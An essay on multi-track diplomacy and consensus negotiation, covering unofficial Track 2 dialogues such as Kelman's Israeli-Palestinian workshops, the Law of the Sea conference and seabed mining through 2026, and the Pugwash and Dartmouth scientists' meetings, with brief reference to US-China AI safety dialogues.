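# Multi-Track Diplomacy and Negotiated Consensus as a Model for Governing Powerful Technologies

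## What multi-track diplomacy is

Multi-track diplomacy combines official negotiation with several kinds of unofficial talks in a single effort. Governments negotiate and sign agreements. Scientists, former officials, business people, clergy and campaigners from the opposing sides meet during those negotiations, and often years before them, to find out what an agreement could contain. The term comes from work on wars and ethnic conflicts, but the practice is older. Scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain began discussing nuclear weapons at the Pugwash conferences in 1957. American and Chinese experts have held similar talks on artificial intelligence, including a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Such talks often aim at negotiated consensus, meaning the parties revise a text until none of them formally objects.

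### Official, unofficial and in between

Davidson and Montville (1981) introduced the terms Track 1 and Track 2 in *Foreign Policy According to Freud*. William Davidson was a psychiatrist, Joseph Montville worked at the US State Department, and their subject was relations between Americans and Russians. Track 1 is what governments do with one another through diplomats. Track 2 is "unofficial, non-structured interaction" between private people, including scientific and cultural exchanges. Their argument for the division was psychological. Leaders have to look strong and prepare for the worst because their followers expect it, while private citizens can assume good will on the other side and see where that leads. Davidson and Montville thought each track needed the other, and that governments still needed official diplomacy, with its posturing and threat of force.

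The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress set up to support peacemaking abroad, classifies the tracks by who takes part. In its 2019 publication *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, Track 1.5 talks mix non-officials with serving officials who attend in a private capacity, while Track 2 talks include no serving officials. Officials in Track 1.5 talks can propose an idea, hear objections to it and report directly to their ministries, and the group can keep meeting if the governments stop speaking. But people sometimes talk more openly when no officials are present, and USIP thinks this may help a Track 2 group get past an impasse.

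The tracks are not sharply separated, and a process can move from one to another. The contacts that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) began as a Norwegian scholar's unofficial initiative and became a negotiation between the two leaderships.

### The nine tracks

The term "unofficial" covers a great many people. According to Rourke and Boyer's *The Institute for Multi-track Diplomacy*, practitioners first divided Track 2 into four tracks (conflict-resolution professionals, business, private citizens and the media), all of which still existed only to influence Track 1. In 1991, Louise Diamond, a peace educator, and John McDonald, a former American ambassador, expanded the scheme to nine tracks. They founded the Institute for Multi-Track Diplomacy (IMTD) the next year. In *Multi-Track Diplomacy*, Diamond and McDonald (1996) treat the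 nine tracks as parts of one system, each linked to all the others. The track names below are IMTD's.

| Track | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Government | Israel and the PLO sign the Oslo Accords, 1993 |
| 2. Professional conflict resolution | Harvard psychologists run workshops for Israelis and Palestinians |
| 3. Business | South African executives fly to Zambia to meet the exiled African National Congress, 1985 |
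| 4. Private citizens | Jews and Palestinians in California start a "living room" dialogue group, 1992 |
| 5. Research, training and education | Diamond and McDonald's institute trains more than 2,500 Greek and Turkish Cypriots over eight years |
| 6. Peace activism | The International Campaign to Ban Landmines presses governments for a treaty in the 1990s |
| 7. Religion | The Catholic Community of Sant'Egidio hosts the talks that end Mozambique's civil war, 1992 |
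| 8. Funding | The industrialist Cyrus Eaton pays for early Pugwash conferences |
| 9. Media and public opinion | A satellite broadcast links studio audiences in Seattle and Leningrad, 1985 |

Officials were slow to accept these ideas. For eighteen months, the State Department held back a book on Track 2 that McDonald had co-edited. It came out in 1987, and two decades later he told Voice of America that some governments still did not understand the concept.

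The list is a useful checklist of who is missing from a peace effort, but it does not explain how a church or a foundation changes a government's mind, and only Track 1 can bind a state. The list also gives "Track 2" a second, narrower meaning. USIP uses the broader one, any unofficial talks among people who do not represent their governments, as do people who speak of Track 2 talks on nuclear weapons or AI. The peace scholar John Paul Lederach sorted the same people by rank instead of profession, in a pyramid that FBA, the Folke Bernadotte Academy in Sweden, describes as top leaders, middle-range leaders and grassroots. Organisers of unofficial talks recruit mostly from the middle layer.

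### Running a dialogue

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, spent decades bringing Israelis and Palestinians together in what he called problem-solving workshops. In *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, he traces the method to the conflict theorist John Burton and reports that students and associates carried it to Cyprus, Northern Ireland, Sri Lanka, Colombia and South Africa. It starts from Burton's distinction between settling a conflict and resolving it. In a settlement, each side gets what its power allows, and someone has to monitor compliance. A resolution meets needs on both sides, such as security or recognition, so that each has its own reasons to keep the agreement. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) adapt this kind of practice to meetings of American and Chinese AI researchers, drawing on lessons from Pugwash and the 1975 Asilomar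 conference, where biologists worked out safety guidelines for recombinant DNA.

Multi-track diplomacy first needs a convener, because parties who distrust each other may still both trust a host. Kelman told Blanck, in *Transcript of an interview with Herb Kelman*, that he had travelled regularly to the Middle East for six or seven years to build contacts and credibility, and that he could not have kept up with several conflicts at once. He wanted enemies to trust the situation, and did not expect them to trust each other by the end of a weekend. A convener's funding can undermine that trust. Guest and colleagues note that Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because so much of its funding came from Eaton, whom critics thought partial to communism. They advise organisers to seek funding from non-partisan foundations and to meet in a country on fair terms with both powers,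 such as Singapore or Switzerland.

Kelman then looked for people who had political influence but were not decision makers. *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution* (Demirdöğen, 2011) lists parliamentarians, party leaders, former diplomats and officers, think-tank members, scholars, journalists and some graduate students who were heading for politics. The organisers wanted people near the centre of their own political spectrum whom others at home would listen to. Attendance sometimes had to be negotiated. In *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, Nadim Rouhana describes meetings he ran with Kelman before the Oslo process, when Israeli law forbade contact with PLO representatives. The Palestinians would come only with the PLO's explicit approval and with a PLO member among them.

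Before the talks open, the group agrees on what participants may disclose. They usually adopt the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Deciding whether to publish the list of participants is harder, because secrecy protects careers while publicity lends weight to the result. Guest and colleagues leave that decision to the organisers of each meeting, though they would not try to hide the names from governments. Kelman refused to tape his workshops. He once asked people about using video and dropped the idea because of their reaction. The workshops were meant to get enemies to talk to each other and not to their constituencies, and a recording would encourage them to speak to the audience at home. In the workshops he held with his Harvard class, students sat behind a one-way mirror, with everyone's knowledge, and took near-verbatim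 notes in half-hour shifts.

According to Demirdöğen, a typical workshop brought together three to six people from each side for two and a half days. In the class version, the organisers first met each party alone for three hours to explain the rules and hear its concerns. Four Israelis, four Palestinians and eight organisers then met for ten sessions of about ninety minutes each. The agenda was loose and mattered less than the order of discussion. Each side first set out its needs, its fears and the political constraints it worked under. The group then looked for solutions that met both sides' needs.

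Kelman did most of his work before the sessions began and intervened little during them. He opened each session with a summary of what he thought had happened in the previous one. Participants usually disputed it, and the dispute cleared things up. Occasionally he asked whether a puzzling exchange at the table reproduced a pattern in the conflict outside, or pointed out a parallel between the two sides, which neither liked to hear. He limited these remarks to relations between the communities and did not comment on the participants' personalities.

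Many workshops produce ideas but no document. Others aim for a joint statement, a proposal or a draft agreement, which the participants have to write together. When a meeting deadlocks over wording, Guest and colleagues suggest splitting it into working groups, which may find it easier to reach a position everyone can share. Edy Kaufman, in *Toward Innovative Solutions*, puts consensus exercises on the sixth day of a longer workshop, after the participants have built some trust. An Israeli-Palestinian group that grew out of Kelman's work first met in May 1994, with the express purpose of publishing joint papers on questions the Oslo negotiators had postponed. One paper addressed the Palestinian claim to a right of return. Such texts commit only the people who write them, so a private group can sometimes agree on matters that would stall a conference of states under formal consensus procedure.

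Kaufman devotes the final phase of the workshop to preparing participants for the last stage, the return home. Serving officials report to their agencies; the others brief officials they know, or write and speak in public. In *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, Kelman and Cohen noted that the conditions that help people change their minds may also make it harder to pass the change on to policy makers. A secluded weekend in an academic setting makes participants more willing to reconsider their positions, but it also leaves them thinking differently from colleagues who stayed behind.

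### How ideas reach governments

Practitioners call it "transfer" when an idea or text moves from unofficial talks into official policy. The simplest route is a briefing, in which a participant writes a confidential memo or talks to a minister or mediator. When the talks are a continuing series, participants try an idea on officials at home, bring the officials' objections to the next meeting, and revise the idea.

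People carry ideas into official negotiations as well. One of the Israelis who met the PLO's representative in Rouhana's workshops later became a cabinet minister. Someone with that experience enters an official negotiation already knowing the other side's politics, which words are sensitive, and a few people to contact.

Dialogue participants can reach officials through the public by giving speeches and interviews or by publishing op-eds, joint papers or a readout, which is a short public summary of a meeting. For AI, Guest and colleagues think readouts could help if two countries each hold back on safety because they believe the other would never reciprocate. A readout showing that experts in both countries share the same worries may weaken that belief.

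Governments can also test an offer without committing to it. A participant arranges with officials to raise a possible concession as a personal idea. If the other side rejects it, the government has made no offer and can deny that it meant to make one. If the response is encouraging, diplomats can take up the idea themselves.

An idea that fails on every one of these routes may still matter later. Rouhana expects the stronger party to dismiss many proposals that treat both sides' needs as equal, but a change of leadership, a shift in power or a painful stalemate can make them useful again. The political scientist Alexander George called this a capital investment in political ideas, though it may yield nothing.

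### Objections and replies

Sceptics doubt that workshop participants have any influence. Four to eight people a side are a tiny fraction of those who could sway a conflict. Rouhana, himself an organiser, thinks organisers tend to forget this because they see the conflict mainly through the workshop, and so come to report trust among a dozen people as trust between two nations. Practitioners reply that they pick participants for their reach and promise little; Kelman told Blanck that he claimed "only a very small contribution" to policy. The number of participants also grows with repeated meetings, and the hundreds of Israeli-Palestinian meetings before Oslo produced a group of people who favoured negotiation. Rouhana grants that this may have helped the Israeli government once it wanted to talk to the PLO. He finds no evidence that the meetings made it want to, and gives more weight to the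 continuing confrontation on the ground, the PLO's weakness after the Gulf War and the fall of the Soviet Union.

Other critics complain that participants are too close to the state and merely recite its positions. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants in AI talks to be closer to their government, on average, than Americans are to theirs. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which they counted among the leading developers of the time, received funds from the central and city governments. Soviet scientists at Pugwash were in much the same position. Such people may be unable to say what they think, and listeners cannot easily tell whether they are giving their own opinion or following instructions. Guest and colleagues would still invite them. The argument for inviting them is that their ties to the government also let them speak to its officials. The Palestinians who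 came with the PLO's approval were less free than independent scholars would have been, but they could tell an Israeli far more about what the PLO might accept. Organisers cannot have both full independence and full access, and the choice between them depends on the purpose of the dialogue.

Another criticism is that talk replaces action. Rouhana reports that many people in the Middle East refer to the "dialogue industry", the stream of meetings that European institutions in particular kept going. He also rejects the common assumption that any contact between adversaries is better than none. Critics of a workshop on Northern Ireland that the psychologist Leonard Doob ran in the 1970s said it had done the opposite of what he intended. Participants who come home with sympathy for the enemy also risk being treated as traitors. In talks on technology, researchers who meet to discuss safety may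 pass on know-how for building more powerful systems, so Guest and colleagues recommend a rule against sharing technical specifics.

Practitioners answer this criticism by saying that unofficial talks run alongside official ones and are most useful when officials are not speaking or have run out of ideas. USIP adds that organisers should set achievable aims for each phase and establish channels for passing results to officials. The reply is fair only for dialogues that have such aims and channels.

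### What would show an effect

Rouhana breaks the question into a sequence of steps. Participants have to learn something about the other side, retain it when they go home, and use it in what they say and do, and that use has to affect the conflict. Researchers can look for learning in meeting notes, for retention in interviews held months later, and for use in participants' speeches and articles. None of these steps happens automatically. In the continuing workshops, participants came back having lost some of what they had understood, especially after the conflict had worsened, and had to learn it again.

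Controlled comparisons are rare because influential politicians will not let researchers randomly assign them to attend a workshop or not, though students are more willing. Rouhana reports that Bargal and Bar compared Arab and Jewish high-school students who attended workshops between 1984 and 1988 with others who did not. Attitudes improved in some years and worsened in others, and the researchers suspected that political events had influenced them more than the workshops had. They also doubted that their questionnaires had captured every change.

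Kelman had testimonials for his workshops, some from political figures who said he and his colleagues had contributed directly to peace between Egypt and Israel. He had also noticed participants speaking and acting differently afterwards. He declined to call this proof, since the participants were already inclined to such efforts and were involved in several others. In 1995 he went further and argued that the workshops had contributed to the Oslo accords by preparing negotiators, supplying ideas and improving the political atmosphere. Demirdöğen accepts this claim, largely on Kelman's authority. Rouhana, who had run workshops with Kelman, finds no clear empirical evidence for it. His caution seems right, since many other factors also favored an agreement.

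A trail of dated documents and named people would be more convincing. It would start in a dialogue's papers with a proposal that no government had yet put forward, continue with the memo or person that took it to an official, and end with the same proposal in an official text, preferably in the same words. Testimony from the official who received the proposal should count for more than testimony from the organiser who sent it. Even with a complete trail, the government might have reached the same proposal unaided, so an investigator also has to ask what else was moving it in that direction. Talks on weapons and technology ought to be easier to trace than attempts to soften ethnic hatred, because they often produce a specific limit or rule whose wording a historian can follow from one draft to the next.

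## How consensus is negotiated, with the Law of the Sea conference as the example

Once governments take up an idea from unofficial talks, they have to get other governments to agree to it, and in many forums any one government can block it. Delegates to the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea worked under conditions close to this from 1973 to 1982. More than 150 states took part, and the treaty they wrote covers navigation, fishing, pollution and the minerals of the deep ocean floor. In *Negotiating by Consensus*, the political scientist Barry Buzan called the conference a major international experiment in decision making by consensus. Later treaty talks borrowed many of its methods. Consensus broke down in the last weeks over seabed mining, which governments are still arguing about in 2026.

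### The absence of objection

Article 161 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection". The definition is part of the voting rules for the Council of the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which manages mining beyond national waters. Under this definition, a government can criticize a proposal in a speech and still let it through. Unanimity is harder to get because every state has to vote yes, so one abstention prevents it. Ministers with critics at home value the difference because they can accept a text and truthfully say that they never voted for it.

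Article 161 also gives the Council's President 14 days after a member submits a proposal to determine whether anyone would object. If so, the President has three days to convene a committee of at most nine members, which has another 14 days to look for a version that nobody would block. If the committee fails, it must report the grounds of the opposition. These enquiries matter because silence in a meeting is ambiguous. Vicente Marotta Rangel, a Brazilian jurist, thought that the validity of consensus depends on how far the chair investigates possible objections.

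The drafters let the Council settle most matters by majorities of various sizes and reserved consensus for the most sensitive ones, including the mining regulations and amendments to the mining part of the treaty. They reversed the rule for mining plans recommended by the ISA's technical commission. Such a plan would go through unless the Council rejected it by consensus, excluding the state that had applied or sponsored the applicant. One friendly government could therefore save the plan by opposing its rejection. A consensus rule favours those who are content with the default outcome, which in this case was approval.

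Under majority voting, one state can't block a treaty alone, but a state that loses the vote can usually refuse to join. Members of the ozone treaty, however, agreed in advance that a majority could bind all of them to some adjustments. In weapons talks, one or two governments have used the consensus rule to block texts that nearly everyone else wanted.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, uses a rule between unanimity and majority voting called rough consensus. Resnick (2014) explains the rule in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*. The chair of a working group asks whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why. If the group has examined the objection and has good reasons to go ahead, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees, though the objector can appeal. Chairs are not supposed to decide by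 counting supporters. A hundred people in favour may fall short of rough consensus if five have a serious objection that nobody has answered. Groups sometimes hum for or against a question to give the chair a sense of their views, partly because the organisation has no fixed membership that could vote.

Resnick also rejects "horse-trading", in which two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal, because it leaves both defects in the design. Rejecting such trades makes sense in engineering, where an objection can turn out to be mistaken. But a state that objects to losing its fishing grounds has not made a technical mistake, and a chair cannot overrule it by pointing out that the group has considered the matter. Diplomats usually have to offer such a state something in return.

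### Putting off the vote

The conference grew out of a 1967 speech by Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN. He proposed reserving the deep seabed for peaceful purposes and using its resources in the interests of mankind. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction was "the common heritage of mankind", and in 1973 it convened the conference to address the whole law of the sea.

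Votes at UN conferences in 1958 and 1960 had failed to settle how far a state's territorial sea should extend from its coast, the second by a single vote. By 1973 developing countries were numerous enough, or nearly so, to win any vote, but industrial states owned most of the ships and all of the mining technology. According to a United Nations anniversary account (2014), the participants recognised that voting through a majority view would not produce a lasting legal regime.

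The conference settled on what it called a gentleman's agreement. It would make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance and would not vote on them until it had exhausted those efforts. Deciding that they were exhausted required a separate vote, with a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting that included a majority of all states taking part in the session.

The conference's rule was weaker than a pure consensus rule, and probably better for bargaining. The industrial states had time to negotiate and knew that nobody could call a surprise vote. A government that blocked everything knew that the others could eventually go ahead without it.

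### One draft and many small meetings

Unusually for the UN, the conference opened without a draft treaty. A preparatory committee had left it a long list of issues and a mass of rival proposals. Negotiators often deal with such material by putting square brackets around whatever they have not agreed. For example, a draft might read "A contractor [shall] [should] stop work if monitoring shows [serious] harm". The brackets show where the disagreements lie, and delegates try to remove them one by one. But a delegation can easily add a bracket, and a text can stay full of them for years.

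In 1975 the conference asked the chairmen of its three main committees each to write a single negotiating text. They had no instructions on substance and could choose among the proposals or draft their own provisions. The President, Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, wrote a text on the settlement of disputes, and in November he presented a second revision of that part in the United Nations' *Revised single negotiating text* (1976). Once there was a single draft, a delegation that disliked an article had to persuade others to change it, rather than just insist on its own version as it could before.

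This gave the chairmen enormous power, according to the United Nations account, and they could misuse it. In 1977 Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed mining, altered a compromise that Jens Evensen of Norway had worked out in informal talks, and the United States called the result unacceptable. The conference then agreed that its officers would revise the text only if a change had widespread and substantial support.

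By then the officers had merged the drafts into one composite text, and seven small groups took on the hardest remaining issues. Small groups suit this work because the chair can bring in the states that care most, including the likely objectors, and keep no official record, so a delegate can try out a concession and withdraw it the next day. If the group finds an answer, the chair can present it as his own proposal so that no government appears to give in to another. ISA delegates still work this way. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 31 July 2026* (2026) describes members of the Assembly, in which every ISA member has a seat, spending their last morning in informal discussions and then taking several decisions on time.

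### Trading across issues

The delegates also decided to treat the whole law of the sea as a package deal. Coastal states would get control of fish and minerals out to 200 nautical miles. Naval powers would get a right of passage through straits that wider territorial seas would otherwise have closed to them. Landlocked states would get a claim to some of their neighbours' surplus fish, and developing countries would get an international authority over the deep seabed. Many of these provisions would have failed if states had considered them separately.

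To see why, suppose states A, B and C are negotiating over issues X and Y. Each number is what a state gains or loses compared with having no agreement.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| Y alone | −1 | +4 | +1 |
| X and Y together | +3 | +2 | +2 |
| Together, and A pays C 1.5 | +1.5 | +2 | +3.5 |

When each issue comes up alone, state B vetoes issue X and state A vetoes issue Y. Passing both together leaves all three states better off. Under majority rule, A and C would have passed X, but B would then have had to trust them to pass Y as well.

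Suppose that C has an outside option worth 3, perhaps a separate arrangement with another country. The package gives C only 2, so C blocks it, even though C gains from both issues. A can save the deal by paying C 1.5, which leaves C with 3.5 and A with 1.5. Any payment between 1 and 3 would work, since C needs more than 1 to prefer the deal and A gains only 3 from the package. If B contributes too, the three states can reach a deal as long as C's outside option is worth less than 7, their total gain from the package. If it is worth more than that, even a skilful chair cannot broker a deal.

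Real negotiators do not know each other's numbers. C has an incentive to claim that its outside option is worth 4 when it is worth 3, and A may refuse a fair payment because it suspects a bluff. Governments often do not know their own numbers either, especially for an industry that does not yet exist.

Delegates also have to protect a package while they are negotiating it. If A accepts Y in exchange for X in the first year, B could keep that concession and veto X in the second. Negotiators therefore work on the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, so A's acceptance of Y lapses if X is rejected. The finished convention prohibits reservations unless an article expressly permits them, because otherwise B could ratify the treaty and exempt itself from X.

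A drawback of the principle is that one unsolved problem holds up everything else. As early as the 1970s, critics called it a major error to negotiate the entire law of the sea at once, because delegates kept postponing the difficult decisions. By the end of the decade most of the treaty was nearly ready, and seabed mining was the main issue delaying it.

### The MIT model

Parts of the Pacific floor are covered with nodules, potato-sized lumps rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Delegates had to decide what mining companies would pay the ISA for the right to collect them. Many developing countries expected vast profits, while the companies called the business marginal and risky. Nobody had ever run such a mine, so neither side could prove its case.

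A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under J. D. Nyhart had meanwhile built a computer model of a hypothetical deep-sea mining project, published in 1978. The model covered exploration, mining, transport and processing on land. A user could enter assumptions about costs, metal prices and payments to the ISA and see what return investors would earn. The US government's Sea Grant programme supported the research, but the team did not work for any delegation. Quaker and Methodist campaigners who followed the conference arranged seminars at which the team explained the model to delegates.

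*Getting to Yes*, by Roger Fisher and William Ury, describes the model's effect on the negotiations. India, speaking for developing countries, had proposed an initial fee of $60 million per mining site, and the United States wanted no initial fee at all. The model showed the Indian delegate that his fee, due about five years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible. For a company whose capital costs 15 per cent a year, for example, paying $60 million five years early is equivalent to paying about $121 million when revenue begins. The delegate said he would reconsider. The Americans, who had relied mostly on the mining companies for their figures, learned from the same model that a mine could afford some initial fee, and they changed their position too.

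The group negotiating the payments, led by Tommy Koh of Singapore, settled on a small fixed fee and a choice of two schemes. A company could pay a royalty of 5 per cent of the value of its metals for ten years and 12 per cent after that, or a lower royalty plus a share of profits that rose with its rate of return. The profit-sharing scheme made use of the disagreement about how rich the mines would be, because the ISA would collect a great deal if the developing countries were right and little if the companies were.

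James Sebenius, who served on the US delegation, studied this case and three others in which analysts had brought models into policy negotiations. He concluded in *The computer as mediator* (1982) that a model can do some of a mediator's work if it appears independent and credible. The parties can use it to learn about the problem and identify possible joint gains. A delegate can also be "convinced" by a calculation without "conceding" to an opponent, which is easier to explain at home. He warned that such models may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values or ideologies clash.

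Transfer is better documented here than in the Israeli-Palestinian workshops. The model's date and authors are known, as are the fees that delegates proposed before and after seeing it. But much of the account still comes from participants, and the two sides might have compromised on the fee anyway. The model also influenced only the payments, and delegates could not use it to decide whether an international body should control the seabed at all.

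### The vote of 1982

Ronald Reagan's new administration reopened that larger question in 1981, when it suspended American agreement to the draft and began a review. Its officials objected to limits on seabed production, to rules that would make companies sell their technology to the ISA's own mining enterprise, and to the way states could amend the mining system. Under Article 155, a review conference would meet 15 years after commercial mining began. If it could not reach consensus within five years, three quarters of the member states could adopt and ratify amendments that would bind the rest.

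Eleven mostly medium-sized Western countries tried to mediate, but their informal proposals did not satisfy everyone. In the UN's official record of the conference, the sponsors of a rival set of amendments explain why. They wanted no amendment to take effect until every member had ratified it, which would have given each member a permanent veto.

In April 1982 the conference declared that it had exhausted its efforts to reach consensus. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and on 30 April the delegates adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting against, each for its own reasons. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union were among those that abstained. When the convention opened for signature that December, 117 states signed it on the first day.

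The numerical example explains much of this. The United States was in C's position. Congress had passed a law in 1980 under which American companies could apply to mine the international seabed, and Washington soon agreed with several allies to respect one another's claims. It also expected to keep the other parts of the package it liked, because it regarded the navigation rules as customary law that applied to everyone. A state has little reason to sign a package deal if it can enjoy the gains without signing. But the American outside option had been much the same under Jimmy Carter, whose negotiators were close to accepting the treaty. The new administration also opposed the mining system on principle, and adjusting the fees would not have removed that objection. Sebenius (1984) analyses both the financial bargain and the American rejection of it in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*.

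### The repair of 1994

In November 1993 the convention received the last of the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force, but almost none came from the industrial states, whose money and companies the ISA needed. By then metal prices had disappointed investors, the Cold War was over and many developing countries had lost interest in state-run mining. UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar had started informal consultations in 1990, and in 1993 delegates began to converge on an anonymous draft they called the "boat paper", after the ship on its cover.

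The result was an agreement on implementing the mining part of the convention. It did not formally amend the convention, but it prevails where the two texts conflict. It removed the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the power to impose amendments by a three-quarters majority. It reserved a Council seat for the state that had the world's largest economy when the convention entered into force, which is the United States, if it ever joins. It also let groups of states on the Council block most substantive decisions. The agreement discarded the detailed payment terms that delegates had worked out with the help of the MIT model, so no company ever paid under them.

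Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the UN, addressed the General Assembly on 27 July 1994 (statement in International Seabed Authority, *Law of the Sea*, 2022). The next day the Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The United States signed it, but the Senate has never approved the convention. Some Americans see no need for it. In *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Groves (2012) argued that domestic law and bilateral agreements already gave American companies what they needed.

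The settlement worked for most other countries. The convention had 166 parties by November 2014, including the European Union, and governments commonly judge each other's conduct at sea by its provisions, even when the state being judged has not joined. The dispute over seabed mining then shifted to its environmental effects. Calfee, in the environmental law journal *Environs*, observed that the settlement had revived the industry's interest just as scientists were finding abundant life on a sea floor they had once thought lifeless.

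### Seabed mining in 2026

The ISA has issued 31 exploration contracts but has no rules for commercial mining. The 1994 agreement kept the requirement that the Council adopt those rules by consensus, and its members want opposite things. More than 40 governments support a moratorium, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), while others complain of delay. The Council finished a second reading of 107 draft regulations in 2025, but IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep-Sea Mining Code* (2025) described the text as still "heavily bracketed". The July 2026 session also ended without a code. Governments that want no mining lose little from deadlock, as long as companies have nowhere else to apply.

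Mining companies can now apply to the United States instead of the International Seabed Authority (ISA). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to facilitate seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that already held ISA exploration contracts through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, then applied to Washington through its American subsidiary. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) certified its exploration application, an early step towards a licence. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see. In Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes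 for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), the company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a permit for commercial recovery.

Other firms have followed. Reporters from the environmental news service Mongabay mapped the main nodule field, between Mexico and Hawaii, for *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (The Maritime Executive, 2026). Companies have requested or received areas there from the United States that together equal about half of what the ISA has designated for mining. Some of these areas overlap with areas under ISA contract or held in reserve for developing countries. Washington also awarded exploration leases in November, but those cover 31.5 million acres of federal waters, according to *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026).

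The ISA has opened an inquiry into whether its contractors broke their obligations. The two subsidiaries took the matter to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in the chamber's first contentious cases. The chamber issued interim orders on 18 July 2026. The orders do not decide the merits, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) explains, and the inquiry can continue. Days later the Council voted to extend the Nauru-sponsored company's exploration contract. Governments stressed that the extension did not signal approval, according to PINA's *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework… again* (2026).

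At the same session, every member backed the ISA's exclusive right to regulate mining beyond national waters. IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules* (2026) adds that members discussed asking the chamber for an advisory opinion on the legal implications of activities outside the convention. The opinion would not bind the United States, which has not joined the convention, but Nauru, Tonga and other member states that sponsor mining companies would find it hard to ignore. No company has yet applied to the ISA to mine commercially, and commercial mining has not begun anywhere.

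## Unofficial talks among scientists and nuclear arms control

The MIT model helped the Law of the Sea delegates partly because neither side had written it. Nuclear negotiators had no such neutral source, since most of the physicists who understood the weapons had worked for one of the governments that owned them. In 1957, some of these physicists from both sides of the Iron Curtain began to meet unofficially. Several of their ideas appeared in official negotiations over the next three decades, but historians still disagree about how much difference the meetings made.

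### Pugwash and Dartmouth

In July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read a statement in London that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It warned that the hydrogen bomb threatened the human race and called on scientists to meet. Soviet scientists could not have attended such a meeting a few years earlier. Rotblat (2001), a physicist who had left the wartime bomb project and later became Pugwash's secretary general, recalled in *Physics Today* that relations between Soviet and Western scientists hardly existed under Stalin.

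In July 1957, twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash at Cyrus Eaton's expense. According to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), the organisation that grew out of this meeting had no formal members. A small Continuing Committee chose whom to invite, often on a colleague's recommendation, and by 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference. The scientists met once or twice a year, later added working groups on particular problems, and tried to pass their findings quietly to officials they knew.

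Norman Cousins, an anti-nuclear campaigner who edited the *Saturday Review*, started the Dartmouth Conferences in 1960. In *The Value of Dialogue Between Adversaries* (2015), James Voorhees, who wrote a history of the conferences, calls them the longest continuous dialogue between Americans and Russians. President Eisenhower had suggested the idea, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *International Amity* (1975). The Ford Foundation paid for the first meeting, at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *U.S.-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960) lists the diplomat George Kennan and the economist Walt Rostow among the Americans. The choreographer Agnes de Mille also attended. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Alla Bobroshova interview*, Bobroshova remembers the participants living together for a week, with no press until the end.

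Rotblat said that people came to Pugwash "representing nobody but ourselves". Because delegates regularly took the positions of their own bloc, Kraft and Sachse treat this as a myth that the organisers needed. Soviet scientists needed the Communist Party's permission to travel and reported to it when they returned. Scientific Russia records that one of the four Soviet participants in 1957, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was an official in the presidium of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In *Party, Peers, Publicity*, the historian Fabian Lüscher describes the scientists' "overlapping loyalties" to the party and to their fellow scientists. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who became a dissident, criticised the limits of this dialogue in letters to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982. According to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, the 1982 letter never reached the anniversary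 meeting he had written it for.

The American participants also had ties to their government. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that some kept in close touch with the White House because it made them more interesting to foreign colleagues. In the early 1960s, the State Department forbade scientists on the advisory board of the US arms control agency to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960, and weeks later both joined Kennedy's White House, Wiesner as science adviser.

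Hardliners on both sides distrusted these talks. A US Senate subcommittee investigated Pugwash in 1961, and some American critics called it a Communist front, while Soviet hawks thought it served Western imperialism. Eaton made things worse in September 1960, when a news agency quoted him blaming the State Department for the choice of Moscow as the next venue. Sachse reports that the angriest reaction came from the American members of Pugwash's own committee. After the scientists dropped Eaton, they were always short of money. According to Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019), a foundation's summary of the historical research, the American group wanted $50,000 for 1963 and in most years made do with about half that.

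### Sealed stations and the test ban

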